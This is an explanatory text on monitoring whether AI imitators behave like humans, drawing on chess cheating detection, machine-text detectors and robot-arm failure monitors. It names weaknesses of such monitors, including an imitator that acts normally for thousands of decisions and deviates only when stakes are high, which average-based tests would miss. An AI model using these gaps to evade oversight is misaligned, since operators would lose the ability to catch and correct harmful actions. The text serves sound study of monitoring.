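The probabilities must add up to one, which determines p₁, the probability of the best move. Two numbers describe the player's skill. A player with a lower sensitivity, s, notices smaller differences between moves, and a player with a higher consistency, c, is less likely to make large mistakes.

The invented example below has four legal moves, and c is 0.5 for both players. For the weaker player, the exponent for the second move is exp((0.1/0.1)^0.5) = 2.72, and 0.649 raised to that power is 0.309.

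| Value lost, in pawns | Weaker player (s = 0.1) | Stronger player (s = 0.025) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 64.9% | 80.3% |
| 0.1 | 30.9% | 19.7% |
| 0.4 | 4.1% | 0.0006% |
| 0.9 | 0.02% | practically 0 |

Chess players have Elo ratings, which rise and fall with their results. A good club player has about 1600, a master 2200 and a contender for the world championship 2800, while the best engines exceed 3500. Regan fitted his model to in-person games from 2010 to 2019 between players of nearly equal rating, so each rating has its own s and c. A second lecture by Regan with the same title describes a third number, h, which accounts for moves that look better or worse when the engine searches less deeply. The model receives no other information about the position, not even where the pieces stand.

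### Projected and actual agreement

A cheat's individual moves do not look strange. In the table, the engine's first choice is always the most probable human move, so it has the lowest action deviation, 0.43 for the weaker player. An honest player's moves would average 0.78. A cheat who always played the engine's first choice would score below that average and never set off an alarm for high deviation.

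Regan's test instead asks whether the player agrees with the engine too often. If pₜ is the projected probability of the engine's first choice in position t, and M is the number of times the player chose it, then

z = (M − Σpₜ) / √(Σpₜ(1 − pₜ)).

The z-score is the difference between actual and projected agreement, divided by the standard deviation, which is the typical size of that difference for honest players. Suppose a player faces 250 positions, and the model gives the engine's first choice a probability of 50 percent in each. The projection is 125 agreements, with a standard deviation of √(250 × 0.5 × 0.5) = 7.9. If the player agrees 150 times, or 60 percent, z is 25/7.9, or about 3.2. An honest player would agree at least that often in about one in 1,300 such series.

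This calculation assumes that each choice is independent of the others, given the probabilities. But a player may follow one plan for several moves, so Regan corrects his scores for this afterwards. If 250 correlated moves contained only as much information as 200 independent ones, z would fall from 3.2 to 2.8.

The result also depends heavily on which positions the player faced. Regan (2025), in *Prof. Regan's statistical system explained*, describes a screening test that compares a player with the average for their rating, and a full test that projects a probability for every move in every position. Screening results can be ready within an hour after the games end, while the full test takes hours of computing per game. Most often, the full test shows that a player with a high screening score had unusually forcing positions, in which the best move was easy to find. If the projection in the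 example were 58 percent instead of 50, the same 150 agreements would give a z of only 0.6.

The first of three measures is agreement with the engine's first choice. The second also counts moves with the same engine score as that choice. The third is the average value lost, scaled to the position, which distinguishes a slightly inferior move from a blunder.

### How high the threshold has to be

FIDE's *Fair Play Regulations* (2024) combine the three measures into a single z. Without other evidence, a z above 5.00 for games played in person, or above 4.25 for online games, creates a presumption of cheating. If FIDE brings a case, the player has to rebut that presumption. A z of 2.50 or more can support other evidence, such as a hidden phone, so the score of 3.2 in the example would not be enough by itself.

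The thresholds are high partly because few players cheat. Regan estimates that between one in 5,000 and one in 10,000 players cheat in person, and between one in 50 and one in 200 cheat online. Among 10,000 players, about eight honest ones would reach a z of 3.2 by chance. In person, the group would include only one or two cheats, so most players with that score would be innocent. Online, it would include 50 to 200 cheats, and if the test caught them all, most players above 3.2 would be guilty.

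More tests also produce more false alarms. According to Regan, FIDE events with prizes produce nearly 100,000 player records a year, so about three honest players a year should reach a z of 4. In 2023 his screening gave a score equivalent to five standard deviations to a player rated in the 1400s who had scored only four points out of nine. Monitoring imitators on a large scale would have the same problem. Scoring every hour of driving by 1,000 cars on the road around the clock would take 8.8 million tests a year, and even a threshold of five would produce two or three false alarms.

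Regan checks the false-alarm rate by running the test on large groups of presumably honest players, whose scores follow the expected bell curve. He is less definite about how many cheats the test catches, and says its sensitivity could perhaps be improved. As in the hospital studies, nobody has a complete list of the cases that raised no alarm.

### Why many moves can prove what one cannot

A single agreement with an engine means almost nothing, because players rated between 1400 and 2800 agree with one in 39 to 61 percent of positions. But if a player keeps agreeing more often than projected, the excess grows in proportion to the number of positions, while the standard deviation grows only with the square root of that number. An agreement rate of 60 percent against a projected 50 percent gives a z-score of 0.6 over 10 positions, 3.2 over 250 and 5.0 over 625.

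The same summing could detect an imitator that brakes slightly harder than people do at every junction, as with the car stuck at a green light.

Adding up evidence also magnifies errors in the human model. Suppose an honest player rated 2100 now plays at the level of 2400. Regan's figures imply an agreement rate of nearly 55 percent for such a player, while the model projects 50. This difference adds about 1.5 to the expected z over 250 positions and about 3 over 1,000. An imitator that acts ten times a second makes 1,000 decisions in under two minutes. Its successive decisions are far from independent, so the evidence would build up more slowly than the number of decisions suggests, but a monitor that ran for long enough would still flag a small error in the human model as unhuman behaviour.

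### Rare deviations that matter

Summing works poorly when the deviations are rare. Suppose a player plays an engine's first choice once per game, in a position where they would otherwise have played a different move. With 40 scored positions per game and a projected agreement rate of 50 percent, this raises the expected number of agreements per game from 20 to 21. Over a nine-game tournament, z would average 0.9. The player would need about 250 games for the average to reach 5.

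A single move can still greatly affect the result. Keren (2026), in *How Much Can a Few Engine Moves Help?*, measured this by having copies of the engine Stockfish, weakened to a rating of 1500, play each other. A far stronger copy could replace a limited number of White's moves with its own. A win counted as 1, a draw as 0.5 and a loss as 0.

| Help given to White | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.51 |
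| One move, chosen at random | 0.51 |
| Five moves, chosen at random | 0.59 |
| One well-chosen move | 0.71 |
| Two well-chosen moves | 0.82 |

People would probably gain less than these programs did. Keren compared the programs' games with human games at the same rating and found that people were worse at turning an advantage into a win. Adjusting for this gives an estimated score of 0.63 with one well-chosen move. The Elo formula predicts the same score against an opponent rated about 90 points lower.

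Keren did not run a cheating detector on these games, so the study does not show how many of the interventions a detector would catch. Regan's measure of value lost might catch more than the count of agreements, since it accounts for how serious the avoided mistakes would have been. But honest players also try to find strong moves at critical moments, so a few such moves are weak evidence of cheating.

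An imitator could likewise behave normally for thousands of decisions and deviate only when the stakes were high. A test of its average behaviour would probably miss this. An alarm that checks each action could catch it, but only if the action were so unlikely for a person that one instance was enough to trigger the alarm. For example, the alarm could catch a car stopping dead on a clear motorway, but it might miss the approval of an unwise loan if human loan officers sometimes approve such loans too.

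### Models that learn from the board

Regan's model describes a player with very few numbers, and it can be right on average but wrong about particular kinds of position. He tested this by estimating the strength of players rated between 2000 and 2200 from their moves at a 2024 team championship for seniors. The overall estimate was 2125, but it was 2255 in positions where the model predicted at least one and a half times the normal loss of value, and 1800 where it predicted at most half the normal loss. These estimates are uncertain, the last by 180 points either way, but they suggest that the model underestimates how well people play in hard positions and overestimates how well they play in easy ones. A player whose games happened to contain many hard positions could therefore look suspiciously strong.

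Other researchers train neural networks to predict human moves directly from the board. The first version of Maia, from 2020, was a set of networks, each trained on games by players in one rating range. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) presents the latest version, Maia-3. Maia-3 receives the current position, the seven before it and both players' ratings, and assigns a probability to every move.

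Researchers usually measure such a model by how often its most probable move is the one the person played. Monroe and colleagues tested models on 884,049 positions from blitz games, in which each player has only a few minutes. They left out the first ten moves, which models can easily memorise, and moves made when time was nearly up, which are more erratic. Maia-3 predicted 57.1 percent of the moves, compared with 55.9 percent for Allie, the previous best model, 52.0 percent for Maia-2 and 51.6 percent for the original Maia. Maia-3 and Allie use the game's history, while the two older Maias use only the current position. Adding seven earlier positions improved Maia-3 substantially, but using 31 brought no significant further gain.

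Accuracy cannot reach 100 percent, because people with the same rating choose different moves in the same position. Nobody knows exactly how high it can go. Maia-3's first prediction currently differs from about 43 percent of human moves, so an alarm triggered by every mismatch would go off about 17 times in 40 moves by an honest player.

A better alarm would use the probability of the move played. Suppose it goes off when that probability is below one in 1,000, and a position has 20 legal moves. Even if all but one of them were below the threshold, their combined probability would be less than 2 percent. If the model's probabilities were correct, an honest player would trigger the alarm in fewer than 2 percent of such positions. But the alarm would miss most engine assistance, because engines usually recommend moves that people also play.

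Such an alarm depends on very small probabilities being accurate, which the standard measures hardly test. *UniMaia* (Siu and Istead, 2026) reports expected accuracy, the average probability that a model gives to the moves people played, alongside how often the model's most probable move was the one played. One version of the model had higher expected accuracy but predicted slightly fewer moves correctly. Expected accuracy is more relevant to an output check, but it is still insensitive to rare moves. If a model gave one human move in 1,000 a probability of one in a million instead of one in 100, its expected accuracy would fall by only 0.001 percentage points. That move's action deviation would rise from 4.6 to 13.8, enough to make an ordinary human mistake look unhuman.

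Keren points out that a monitor could compare a player with people in general or with that player's own past games. A model of the individual could detect a sudden change in style even if the new style would be normal for the wider population, but it would have less training data and might flag real improvement as an anomaly.

### Move 37

A game-playing program can trigger an output check by playing well, just as the car could by braking faster than any human driver. In March 2016, AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, beat the champion Lee Sedol four games to one. Google, DeepMind's owner, reported after the match that move 37 of the second game had a 1 in 10,000 chance of being played by a human. Fan Hui, a professional whom AlphaGo had beaten the year before, explains on Google Arts & Culture that the figure came from AlphaGo's own calculations.

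A probability of 1 in 10,000 is an action deviation of 9.2, slightly more than that of the worst move available to the weaker player in the chess example, yet AlphaGo's move was excellent. In *From games to biology and beyond*, DeepMind's chief executive, Hassabis (2026), recalls that professional commentators first thought it was a mistake. About a hundred moves later, the stone was exactly where AlphaGo needed it to win.

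The alarm would have correctly indicated that AlphaGo was not playing like a person. The program first learned from the games of human experts, but it then played hundreds of thousands of games against itself and reinforced the moves that won. An operator who needed a faithful imitator would want to know that it had begun to choose moves unlike a person's, even if they were good.

People also play very unlikely moves. Google gave the same 1 in 10,000 estimate for Lee's move 78 in the fourth game, the one he won. Such moves should be expected occasionally, because a Go player often has about 300 legal moves. If 300 moves each had a probability of 1 in 10,000, a person would play one of them 3 percent of the time.

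An operator could send such alarms to human experts instead of blocking the action automatically, but experts who reviewed move 37 on the spot might well have rejected it. In chess, an engine can estimate how good an unusual move is, whether or not people would play it. Driving and medicine rarely have a check as reliable, so an operator there may have to judge an unfamiliar action before seeing the result.

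## Machine-written text and why probable does not mean human

Developers first train language models to imitate a huge collection of text, most of it written by people, by predicting the next token (a word or part of a word). The training penalty is the −log π(a|s) of behavioural cloning, where the situation s is the text so far and the action a is the next token. Later training turns the model into an assistant and can make its writing less like people's.

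Detecting machine-written text is an output check. The prompt may be ordinary, such as a request for a school essay, and the detector must judge whether a person would have written the reply. Machine-written text is often more probable than human text according to a model of human writing, so flagging improbable text is not enough.

### Perplexity

A language model assigns a text a probability by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it. The logarithm of the result is the log-likelihood. It falls as a text gets longer, so researchers usually average it. For a text of L tokens,

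log-perplexity = −(1/L) Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁ … xᵢ₋₁).

If p is a good model of human writing, this is the average action deviation per token. Perplexity is e raised to this average. Three tokens with probabilities of 0.5, 0.1 and 0.02 have a perplexity of 10, so they were as hard to predict, on average, as a choice among ten equally likely tokens.

*The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Holtzman, Buys and colleagues, 2019) compared human text with text from GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. GPT-2 continued the openings of web pages for up to 200 tokens, and the researchers varied the method for choosing each token from the model's probabilities.

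| Source of the text | Perplexity | Passages ending in a repeated phrase |
|---|---|---|
| People | 12.38 | 0.28% |
| Most probable token every time | 1.50 | 73.66% |
| Beam search, which looks for the most probable passage | 1.48 | 28.94% |
| Random draws from the model's probabilities | 22.73 | 0.22% |
| Random draws without the least probable tokens | 13.13 | 0.36% |

At these averages, a 200-token passage from beam search is about 10¹⸴⁴ times as probable as one written by a person, but it reads very unnaturally. One continuation of a story about unicorns repeated the name of a Mexican university over and over. Each time a phrase recurred, the model assigned a higher probability to another repetition.

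Holtzman and colleagues suggest that people avoid stating the obvious, so their writing keeps moving from predictable words to less probable, more informative ones. Purely random draws, however, pick odd tokens too often, because tens of thousands of tokens have tiny probabilities that add up to a substantial share. Each odd token then becomes part of the context for everything that follows.

A monitor that raises an alarm when perplexity exceeds 20 would flag the random draws but pass the endless repetitions from beam search, which have a much lower perplexity than human writing. Lowering the threshold would not help, because the monitor would flag human writing long before it caught the repetitions. A training penalty that only discourages improbable outputs would not discourage the repetitions either.

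### Typicality

The most probable outcome can be an unusual one. Suppose a coin lands heads 90 percent of the time and someone tosses it 100 times. The most probable sequence is 100 heads, but getting exactly ten tails is far more likely than getting none, because about 17 trillion sequences have ten tails and only one has none.

| Number of tails | Probability of each such sequence | Probability of this number of tails | Surprise of each sequence |
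|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.7 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.003% | 10.5 |
| 5 | 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 3.4% | 21.5 |
| 10 | 7.6 × 10⁻¹⁵ | 13.2% | 32.5 |
| 20 | 2.2 × 10⁻²⁴ | 0.12% | 54.5 |

The average surprise, or entropy, of 100 tosses is 32.5, with a standard deviation of 6.6. All heads is 3.3 standard deviations below the average, and 20 tails is 3.3 above. An alarm for high surprise could catch the 20 tails, but it would never catch a trick coin with heads on both sides. An alarm set at three standard deviations in either direction would catch both.

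A sequence is typical if its surprise is close to the entropy. For a text of L tokens, the condition is

|−(1/L) log p(x) − H| ≤ ε,

where H is the expected surprise per token and ε is the tolerance. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, turned this condition into a test for images. Earlier work had found that a model trained on photographs of such things as frogs, horses and trucks gave even higher likelihoods to pictures of house numbers. The new test compares the average surprise of a batch of images with the average over the training data. To set the tolerance, the researchers drew many batches from held-out normal data and recorded how far their averages strayed.

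Estimating the expected surprise from the training data gave markedly better detection than estimating it from images that the model generated. For an imitator, this suggests measuring expected surprise on recorded human actions rather than on the imitator's own.

The test can miss a source whose outputs have the right amount of surprise but differ in other ways. For example, someone who always reports 90 heads followed by 10 tails would match the expected surprise exactly.

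Readers' judgements of text fit the same pattern. For *On the probability-quality paradox in language generation* (2022), Meister, Wiher and colleagues asked people to rate machine-written stories and summaries. In the stories, the surprise of the best-rated texts clustered around the model's entropy, as it did for texts by people. The worst-rated texts tended to be much too probable. *Locally Typical Sampling* (2022) found that individual words in human text also tend to have a surprise close to the model's expected surprise at that point. Expected surprise therefore depends on the situation. In driving, it would be low on an empty motorway and higher when a mattress is in the road.

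Over many decisions, a two-sided test can also flag an imitator that always takes the most probable human action, much as Regan's test flags a chess player who agrees with the engine too often. Such an imitator may still be safe. A single driver with fixed habits could be just as regular, but a crowd of drivers would not be.

### DetectGPT and Binoculars

Detectors of machine-written text mostly look for text that is too predictable. Plain perplexity is a crude score because some subjects are predictable no matter who writes about them. Mitchell, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *DetectGPT*, dealt with this by comparing each passage x with slightly altered versions of itself. A second language model replaces random two-word spans, covering 15 percent of the words, and the method repeats this to produce up to 100 versions. It then calculates

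d = log p(x) − average log p(altered versions)

and divides the result by the standard deviation of the altered versions' log-probabilities. A language model tends to write text near a local peak of its own probability, so most changes make the text less probable. Changes to human text can move the probability either way. Suppose a machine-written passage has a log-probability of −300, and its altered versions average −330 with a standard deviation of 10. Its score is 3. A human passage at −400, whose versions average −402 with the same standard deviation, scores 0.2.

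DetectGPT had an average AUROC of 0.97 on news articles by five models, compared with 0.83 for plain likelihood. On short stories the averages were closer, at 0.97 and 0.95. In these tests DetectGPT used probabilities from the model that had written the text, which outsiders often can't obtain. *Fast-DetectGPT* (2023) avoids repeatedly scoring altered passages by using the conditional probability of each token.

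Hans, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2024), in *Spotting LLMs With Binoculars*, address what they call the capybara problem. If someone asks a chatbot to write about a capybara that is an astrophysicist, the reply will contain surprising combinations of words. They are surprising because of the request, which the detector doesn't see. Binoculars therefore divides the text's surprise by an estimate of how surprising a machine's text would be in the same context:

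B = log-perplexity / log-cross-perplexity.

The denominator uses two similar language models, p₁ and p₂:

log-cross-perplexity = −(1/L) Σᵢ Σᵥ p₁(v | x₁ … xᵢ₋₁) log p₂(v | x₁ … xᵢ₋₁).

At each position i, the inner sum averages the surprise of every possible next token v under the second model, weighting each token by its probability under the first. A text with an average surprise of 2.4 has a ratio of 0.75 if the expected surprise is 3.2, and 1 if the expected surprise is also 2.4. Human text has an average ratio of about 1, and Binoculars classifies any text with a ratio below 0.901 as machine-written. The capybara passage was more surprising than average human text, but its ratio was only 0.73.

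The method detected more than 90 percent of ChatGPT's text in a range of document types, with a false-alarm rate of 0.01 percent. It also classified the United States Constitution as machine-written, with a ratio of 0.76, because language models have largely memorised it. Random strings of tokens had an average ratio of about 1.35, so Binoculars classified them as human. A broken imitator that produced gibberish would therefore pass, but a monitor could catch it by setting an upper limit on the ratio.

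### Trained classifiers and current error rates

A trained classifier learns from labelled examples of human and machine text instead of applying a fixed formula. It is a discriminator, so its ideal score compares how often people produce a given text with how often the models in its training data do. It can use many features besides predictability, but it may have trouble with writers and models unlike those it was trained on.

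*The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) used both approaches on web pages. The classifier was an open version of Pangram, a commercial detector. On RAID, a standard benchmark of fully machine-written English text, the classifier caught 72 percent and Binoculars 73 percent. On texts that people had written together with language models, the classifier caught 94 percent and Binoculars only 34 percent.

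The two detectors' false alarms were almost unrelated. Among 1.77 million English pages from before 2022, when the web contained very little machine-written text, both detectors flagged the same 5,278, compared with 5,422 expected by chance. Flagging a page only when both detectors did would have cut false alarms to about 0.3 percent of these pages, but it would also have missed more machine-written text.

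Visokay and colleagues set the open classifier's threshold to give 1 percent false alarms on benchmark text. On real web pages from before 2022, it flagged 4.5 percent of English pages and 28.5 percent of pages that mixed English with another language. The false alarms clustered on particular websites, probably because the classifier was reacting to page templates. The commercial detector Pangram 4 flagged only two of 20,100 pages from the same period. An engineer who calibrates an imitator's monitor on tidy recordings could likewise get more false alarms than expected from ordinary human behaviour in the field.

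The best current detectors make few errors on standard tests. *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs* (2026) compared seven detectors at fixed thresholds. Pangram had an overall accuracy score of 0.982, followed by GPTZero at 0.909. *Frontier models need only one text* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) compared trained detectors with general-purpose language models that received only a text and a list of questions about it. Pangram 4.1 and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon each caught 97 percent of fully machine-written texts. Of 9,687 English texts by people, Pangram flagged none and Gemini flagged one. One of the researchers works at Pangram's developer.

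This ability is recent. In a smaller sample that included human texts edited by machines, GPT-4o, from 2024, judged 55 percent of the prose correctly, and Claude Fable 5.2 judged 94 percent correctly. Newer text may be harder to judge. Gemini flagged 0.5 percent of 812 recent news articles that Pangram had classified as human, though some of these may have been machine-written.

Error rates also depend on what counts as machine-written. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) tested GPTZero and Pangram on university applications from before ChatGPT. Both rarely labelled an essay as AI, but false alarms were much more common when "mixed" labels counted too. *'Your AI Text is not Mine'* (2026) also found high false-alarm rates, even for Pangram, under some definitions of machine-written text.

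The evidence on human readers is older and less encouraging. Mitchell and colleagues cite a 2019 finding that people did only slightly better than chance at identifying machine-written text, and *Different Time, Different Language* (2026) cites research from 2020 and 2025 that also found this hard for people. But the 2019 result predates chatbots, so it is weak evidence about readers who now see machine-written text every day and may have learned to recognize its patterns.

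### Writers who differ from the average

People writing in a second language often use a smaller vocabulary, which can make their text more predictable. *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025) describes a 2023 test of seven detectors on essays from TOEFL, an English exam for non-native speakers. The detectors wrongly flagged more than half of these essays as machine-written but made almost no errors on essays by American schoolchildren. The TOEFL essays that all seven flagged had significantly lower perplexity than the others. When the researchers simplified the vocabulary of the American essays, the detectors flagged many more of them.

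The bias against non-native English writers varies by detector. Hans and colleagues found that Binoculars correctly classified 99.67 percent of essays from a website for English learners. Park, Jeong and Kim (2026), in *Style as a Confound*, tested 13 freely available detectors on texts, many of them academic, that non-native English speakers had written before ChatGPT. Binoculars flagged almost none, Fast-DetectGPT flagged 25 percent, and a detector based only on how highly a model ranks each token flagged all. Park and colleagues used the same threshold for every detector without tuning it, so the most extreme rates partly reflect a badly placed threshold.

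Their other comparison is less sensitive to that choice. It compares each text with a version corrected by a professional editor, which has the same author and nearly the same content. Editing raised Fast-DetectGPT's false-alarm rate from 25.2 to 31.6 percent, but lowered that of MAGE, a trained classifier, from 16.7 to 7.6 percent. The detectors were therefore reacting to different aspects of style.

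Writing in a second language doesn't always make text more predictable, either. *Different Time, Different Language* found that essays by non-native speakers of Czech had higher average entropy than those by native speakers. A typicality test therefore needs an expected surprise suited to the person or group being tested, much as the chess model needs a player's rating. A test that used a single average for everyone would flag ordinary members of a smaller group as unhuman.

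### Unhuman style and unhuman content

A detector that recognises 97 percent of machine-written text would make a poor monitor for a chatbot, because it would flag nearly all the replies, helpful or harmful, and the operator already knows that a machine wrote them. Style often reveals which lab made the model, too. Desai and colleagues report that Claude Opus 5.5 named the right lab for 98 percent of texts by models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Style can therefore help to identify where a text came from, but it is little help in judging whether the advice in it is sound.

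Desai and colleagues also judged style and content separately. They define a text's ideas as what its author decided to say, including its claims, events and organisation, and its prose as the words used to say it. In one test set, people had written stories in their own words from a language model's ideas. Pangram classified 96 percent of these stories as human, which is correct for the prose but does not show that the ideas came from a machine. When asked about the ideas, Claude Fable 5.2 recognised their machine origin in 98 percent of the stories, but Gemini 4 Argon did so in only 30 percent. IdeaLens, a classifier trained to recognise machine-generated ideas, did so in 68 percent.

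Harmful content may be harder still to detect from probabilities, because it can depend on a single token. Suppose a medical chatbot writes a sound reply of 200 tokens, except that it recommends 5,000 milligrams of a drug where a doctor would write 500. The wrong number has a surprise of 7, while the right one would have had 1. If doctors' replies of this length have an average total surprise of 500, with a standard deviation of 40, the extra 6 makes almost no difference. The monitor could instead flag every token with a surprise of 7 or more. But if one token in 100 of doctors' ordinary writing is that surprising, a sound reply of this length would trigger two false alarms on average.

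A human model for this task would have to separate an unusual choice of words from an unusual recommendation. It could extract the drug and dose from the reply and compare them with what doctors prescribe for similar patients, as the Pittsburgh software does with hospital orders. This would ignore style, but it would cover only the kinds of content the engineer had thought to extract.

Even a perfect model of what people write would miss some harmful replies, because people write harmful things too. A persuasive fraudulent email is quite typical of human writing on the web. A model of how a bank's support staff reply would rate the same email as a large deviation, provided the model responds to the request for a password and not just to the polite tone.

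## Robot arms monitored on both sides

Research on robot arms compares the two checks most directly, because several groups have applied observation checks and action checks to the same runs and counted the failures each caught. But most of the action checks measure how unsure or changeable the robot's own plans are, and few compare those plans with what a person would do.

### Plans made in chunks

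Many recent robot imitators are generative policies, which turn random noise into an action that suits the current observation, usually camera images and the robot's position. The two common types are diffusion policies, like the one in *Diff-DAgger*, and flow-matching policies, which learn a path from noise to action. Different noise can produce different actions for the same observation, so the policy can represent both routes when some demonstrators go left around an obstacle and others go right.

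At each planning step, these policies generate H future actions, called an action chunk. The robot carries out the first h actions, and the policy then generates a new chunk. In PushT, a simulated task in which the robot pushes a T-shaped block onto a target, H is 16 and h is 8. The last eight actions of one chunk therefore cover the same moments as the first eight of the next, and a monitor can compare them. It can also sample many chunks for one observation and measure how much they differ.

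### Scores for observations and for actions

*Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* compared nine scores within a monitoring framework called FAIL-Detect.

| Score | What it receives | What raises it |
|---|---|---|
| logpZO | Observations | An improbable observation, measured after conversion to noise |
| lopO | Observations | An improbable observation, measured directly |
| NatPN | Observations | Little training evidence for this kind of observation |
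| CFM | Observations | A curved path from observation to noise |
| PCA-kmeans | Observations | Distance from clusters of training observations |
| RND | Observations and actions | Failure to predict a random network's output |
| DER | Observations and actions | Uncertainty about which actions go with the observation |
| STAC | Actions | Changes between successive plans |
| SPARC | Actions | Jerky planned movement |

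PCA-kmeans compresses the observations to their main directions of variation and groups the training data around 64 centres. Its score is the distance from a new observation to the nearest centre.

The logpZO score comes from a flow model that learns to turn observations from successful demonstrations into standard Gaussian noise, Z. The score is the squared length of Z. A familiar observation made up of 64 numbers should score about 64, with a standard deviation of about 11, so a score of 120 would be very unusual. The older lopO score estimates the observation's probability directly, which requires a quantity that is hard to calculate accurately for observations with many numbers.

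Random network distillation (RND) is the method that Biré and colleagues used to decide when an expert should take over. For an observation O, the score is the error that the trained network f makes in reproducing the output of the fixed random network g:

‖f(O) − g(O)‖.

The error tends to be large on unfamiliar inputs because nothing in training made f match g there. FAIL-Detect trains its version on pairs of observations and actions from successful demonstrations. Of the nine scores, this one comes close to measuring whether a demonstrator would have taken the same action in the same scene. But it scores the pair as a whole, so a strange scene can raise it as much as a strange action.

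*Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* uses a version that receives only observations, as part of a monitor called FIPER. This version takes the policy's embedding as input, which is a list of numbers that the policy's own vision network produces by condensing the camera images. The embedding worked significantly better than raw images because it leaves out visual details that don't matter to the policy. But if the policy has wrongly learned to ignore something, the embedding may leave that out too, which could hide a problem.

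*Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies* (Agia, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) introduces STAC, short for statistical temporal action consistency. STAC samples a batch of action chunks at each planning step and measures the statistical distance between successive batches over the period where they overlap. A robot may plan to pass an obstacle on the left or on the right, but it should not keep switching between the two. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) states the hypothesis behind STAC, that large distances between plans correlate with later failure.

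FIPER's score for actions is action-chunk entropy. The monitor draws a batch of chunks, divides the space around the gripper into cells, and counts how many of the planned positions fall in each cell at each future moment. If a share p_c of the positions falls in cell c, the entropy for that moment is

−Σ p_c log₂ p_c,

and the score adds this up over the chunk. Suppose a robot may pick up either of two cups, 10 centimetres to its left and right. If half of 32 sampled plans go to each cup, the entropy is 1 bit. If the plans spread evenly over eight cells between the cups, it is 3 bits, and most of them would miss both cups. The standard deviation ranks these cases the wrong way round, at 10 centimetres for the sensible plans and about 6.5 for the confused ones. If all 32 plans go to the same cell, the entropy is zero, wherever that cell is.

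### Thresholds from successful runs

Engineers set the thresholds for these monitors from successful runs alone, using a method called conformal prediction. In the simplest version, they record the highest score in each of M successful runs and sort these peaks from lowest to highest. To keep the false-alarm rate at or below δ, they set the threshold to the peak at position (M + 1)(1 − δ), rounded up.

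With 50 runs and δ = 0.1, the threshold is the 46th-lowest peak. The peak of a new successful run under the same conditions is equally likely to occupy any of 51 places in the ranking. Five of these are above the threshold, so the probability of a false alarm is 5/51, or 9.8 percent. The argument works for any score, whatever its distribution.

The false-alarm bound also holds for a useless score. A monitor that gave every run the same score would never raise an alarm, so it would satisfy the bound while missing every failure. Bounding the miss rate would require failed runs as well. The lowest false-alarm probability that can be guaranteed depends on the number of successful runs. With ten, as in the hardware tests of FIPER and of Agia and colleagues, even a threshold at the highest peak allows a false-alarm probability of 1/11, or 9.1 percent.

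A single threshold for the whole run can be too crude, because scores rise and fall as a task proceeds. A conformal band follows the average score at each moment and adds a margin wide enough to bound the chance of a false alarm over the whole run. FIPER also tests a simpler time-varying threshold that treats each moment separately. This catches more failures but loses the bound, because every step can trigger a false alarm. If each of 30 steps had an independent 5 percent chance of doing so, 79 percent of successful runs would trigger an alarm. Neighbouring steps are usually similar, so the real figure would be lower.

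The guarantee also no longer holds when conditions change. In FAIL-Detect's hardware tests, monitors whose thresholds had been set in familiar conditions sometimes flagged nearly every successful run in unfamiliar ones. Many of these successes were slow or jerky, and the researchers suggest that some should perhaps count as failures. Recalibrating on successful runs from the new conditions helps, but an operator has to collect those runs first.

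### Sliding windows

The designer of a monitor must also choose how many past steps it takes into account. A monitor that reacts to one step at a time is sensitive to brief oddities that the robot can handle. In FIPER's tests, monitors that did this flagged most of the successful runs. STAC originally added up its scores from the start of the run, which gives longer runs higher totals even when their steps are no more unusual. If every step scores 1, a successful run that ends after 40 steps totals 40, while a failed run that continues to the time limit of 75 steps totals 75.

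FIPER adds up only the most recent scores, in a sliding window. With a window of ten steps, both runs in the example would score 10. Windows of 25 and 50 planning steps gave the best results, but the longest runs on two of the five tasks had only 22 and 38 steps, so a 50-step window covered the whole run on those tasks. The time-varying threshold limits the advantage of long runs because it compares each total with those of successful runs at the same moment.

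The choice of window may explain why two groups reported different accuracies for STAC on PushT. Agia and colleagues measured a balanced accuracy (the average of the true-positive and true-negative rates) of over 90 percent. FIPER's developers obtained 71 percent on PushT recordings that Agia's group had published, but they used a 15-step window instead of the running total and chose settings that rewarded early warnings.

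### Which of the nine scores worked

FAIL-Detect's developers, most of them at the Toyota Research Institute, tested the scores on four simulated tasks, including placing a square on a peg and passing a hammer between two arms. In half the settings, the camera moved up ten centimetres partway through the run, as if someone had bumped it. They also tested a real two-armed robot on folding a towel and wiping up a spill. They made these tasks harder by pulling the towel away after the first fold, starting with a crumpled towel beside an unfamiliar blue spatula, or replacing the usual white or grey cleaning towel with a green one. They used 2,000 test runs for the simulated tasks and 50 for the hardware tasks.

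Balanced accuracy averaged about 76 percent in simulation and 74 percent on hardware when the best score was picked separately for each setting. An operator who had to choose one score in advance would probably do worse. LogpZO was the most consistent choice, coming first in more than half of the 16 simulated comparisons and in 7 of the 12 on hardware. RND, which also takes actions as input, was often among the top three but seldom first. The two methods differ in too many other ways to show whether the actions helped.

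STAC came first in four of the simulated comparisons, but it usually raised its alarm after the average successful run would have finished. It took 1.45 seconds per step to draw and compare 256 plans, while logpZO took about 0.04 seconds. The researchers left STAC out of the hardware tests because it was too slow.

Observation checks can do well here partly because the observations include the results of bad actions. The logpZO score jumped when the square slipped from the gripper and when the robot dropped the hammer. By then the failure had already begun, much as SelfOracle's alarms often came when the car was about to leave the road. The researchers also noticed that the learned scores sometimes relied on simple facts, such as whether the gripper was open, and made little use of the camera images.

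### Requiring both alarms

The tests of FIPER covered five tasks, three of them simulated: sorting blocks into boxes, stacking blocks, and PushT. In the other two, a real robot arm folded a rope into a pretzel and a real mobile robot pushed a chair under a table. The results table gives averages over the five tasks for individual scores.

| Score | Type | True-positive rate | True-negative rate | Balanced accuracy |
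|---|---|---|---|---|
| PCA-kmeans | Observations | 99% | 24% | 61% |
| logpZO | Observations | 55% | 84% | 69% |
| RND on observations | Observations | 89% | 45% | 67% |
| STAC | Actions | 52% | 83% | 68% |
| Action-chunk entropy | Actions | 92% | 56% | 74% |

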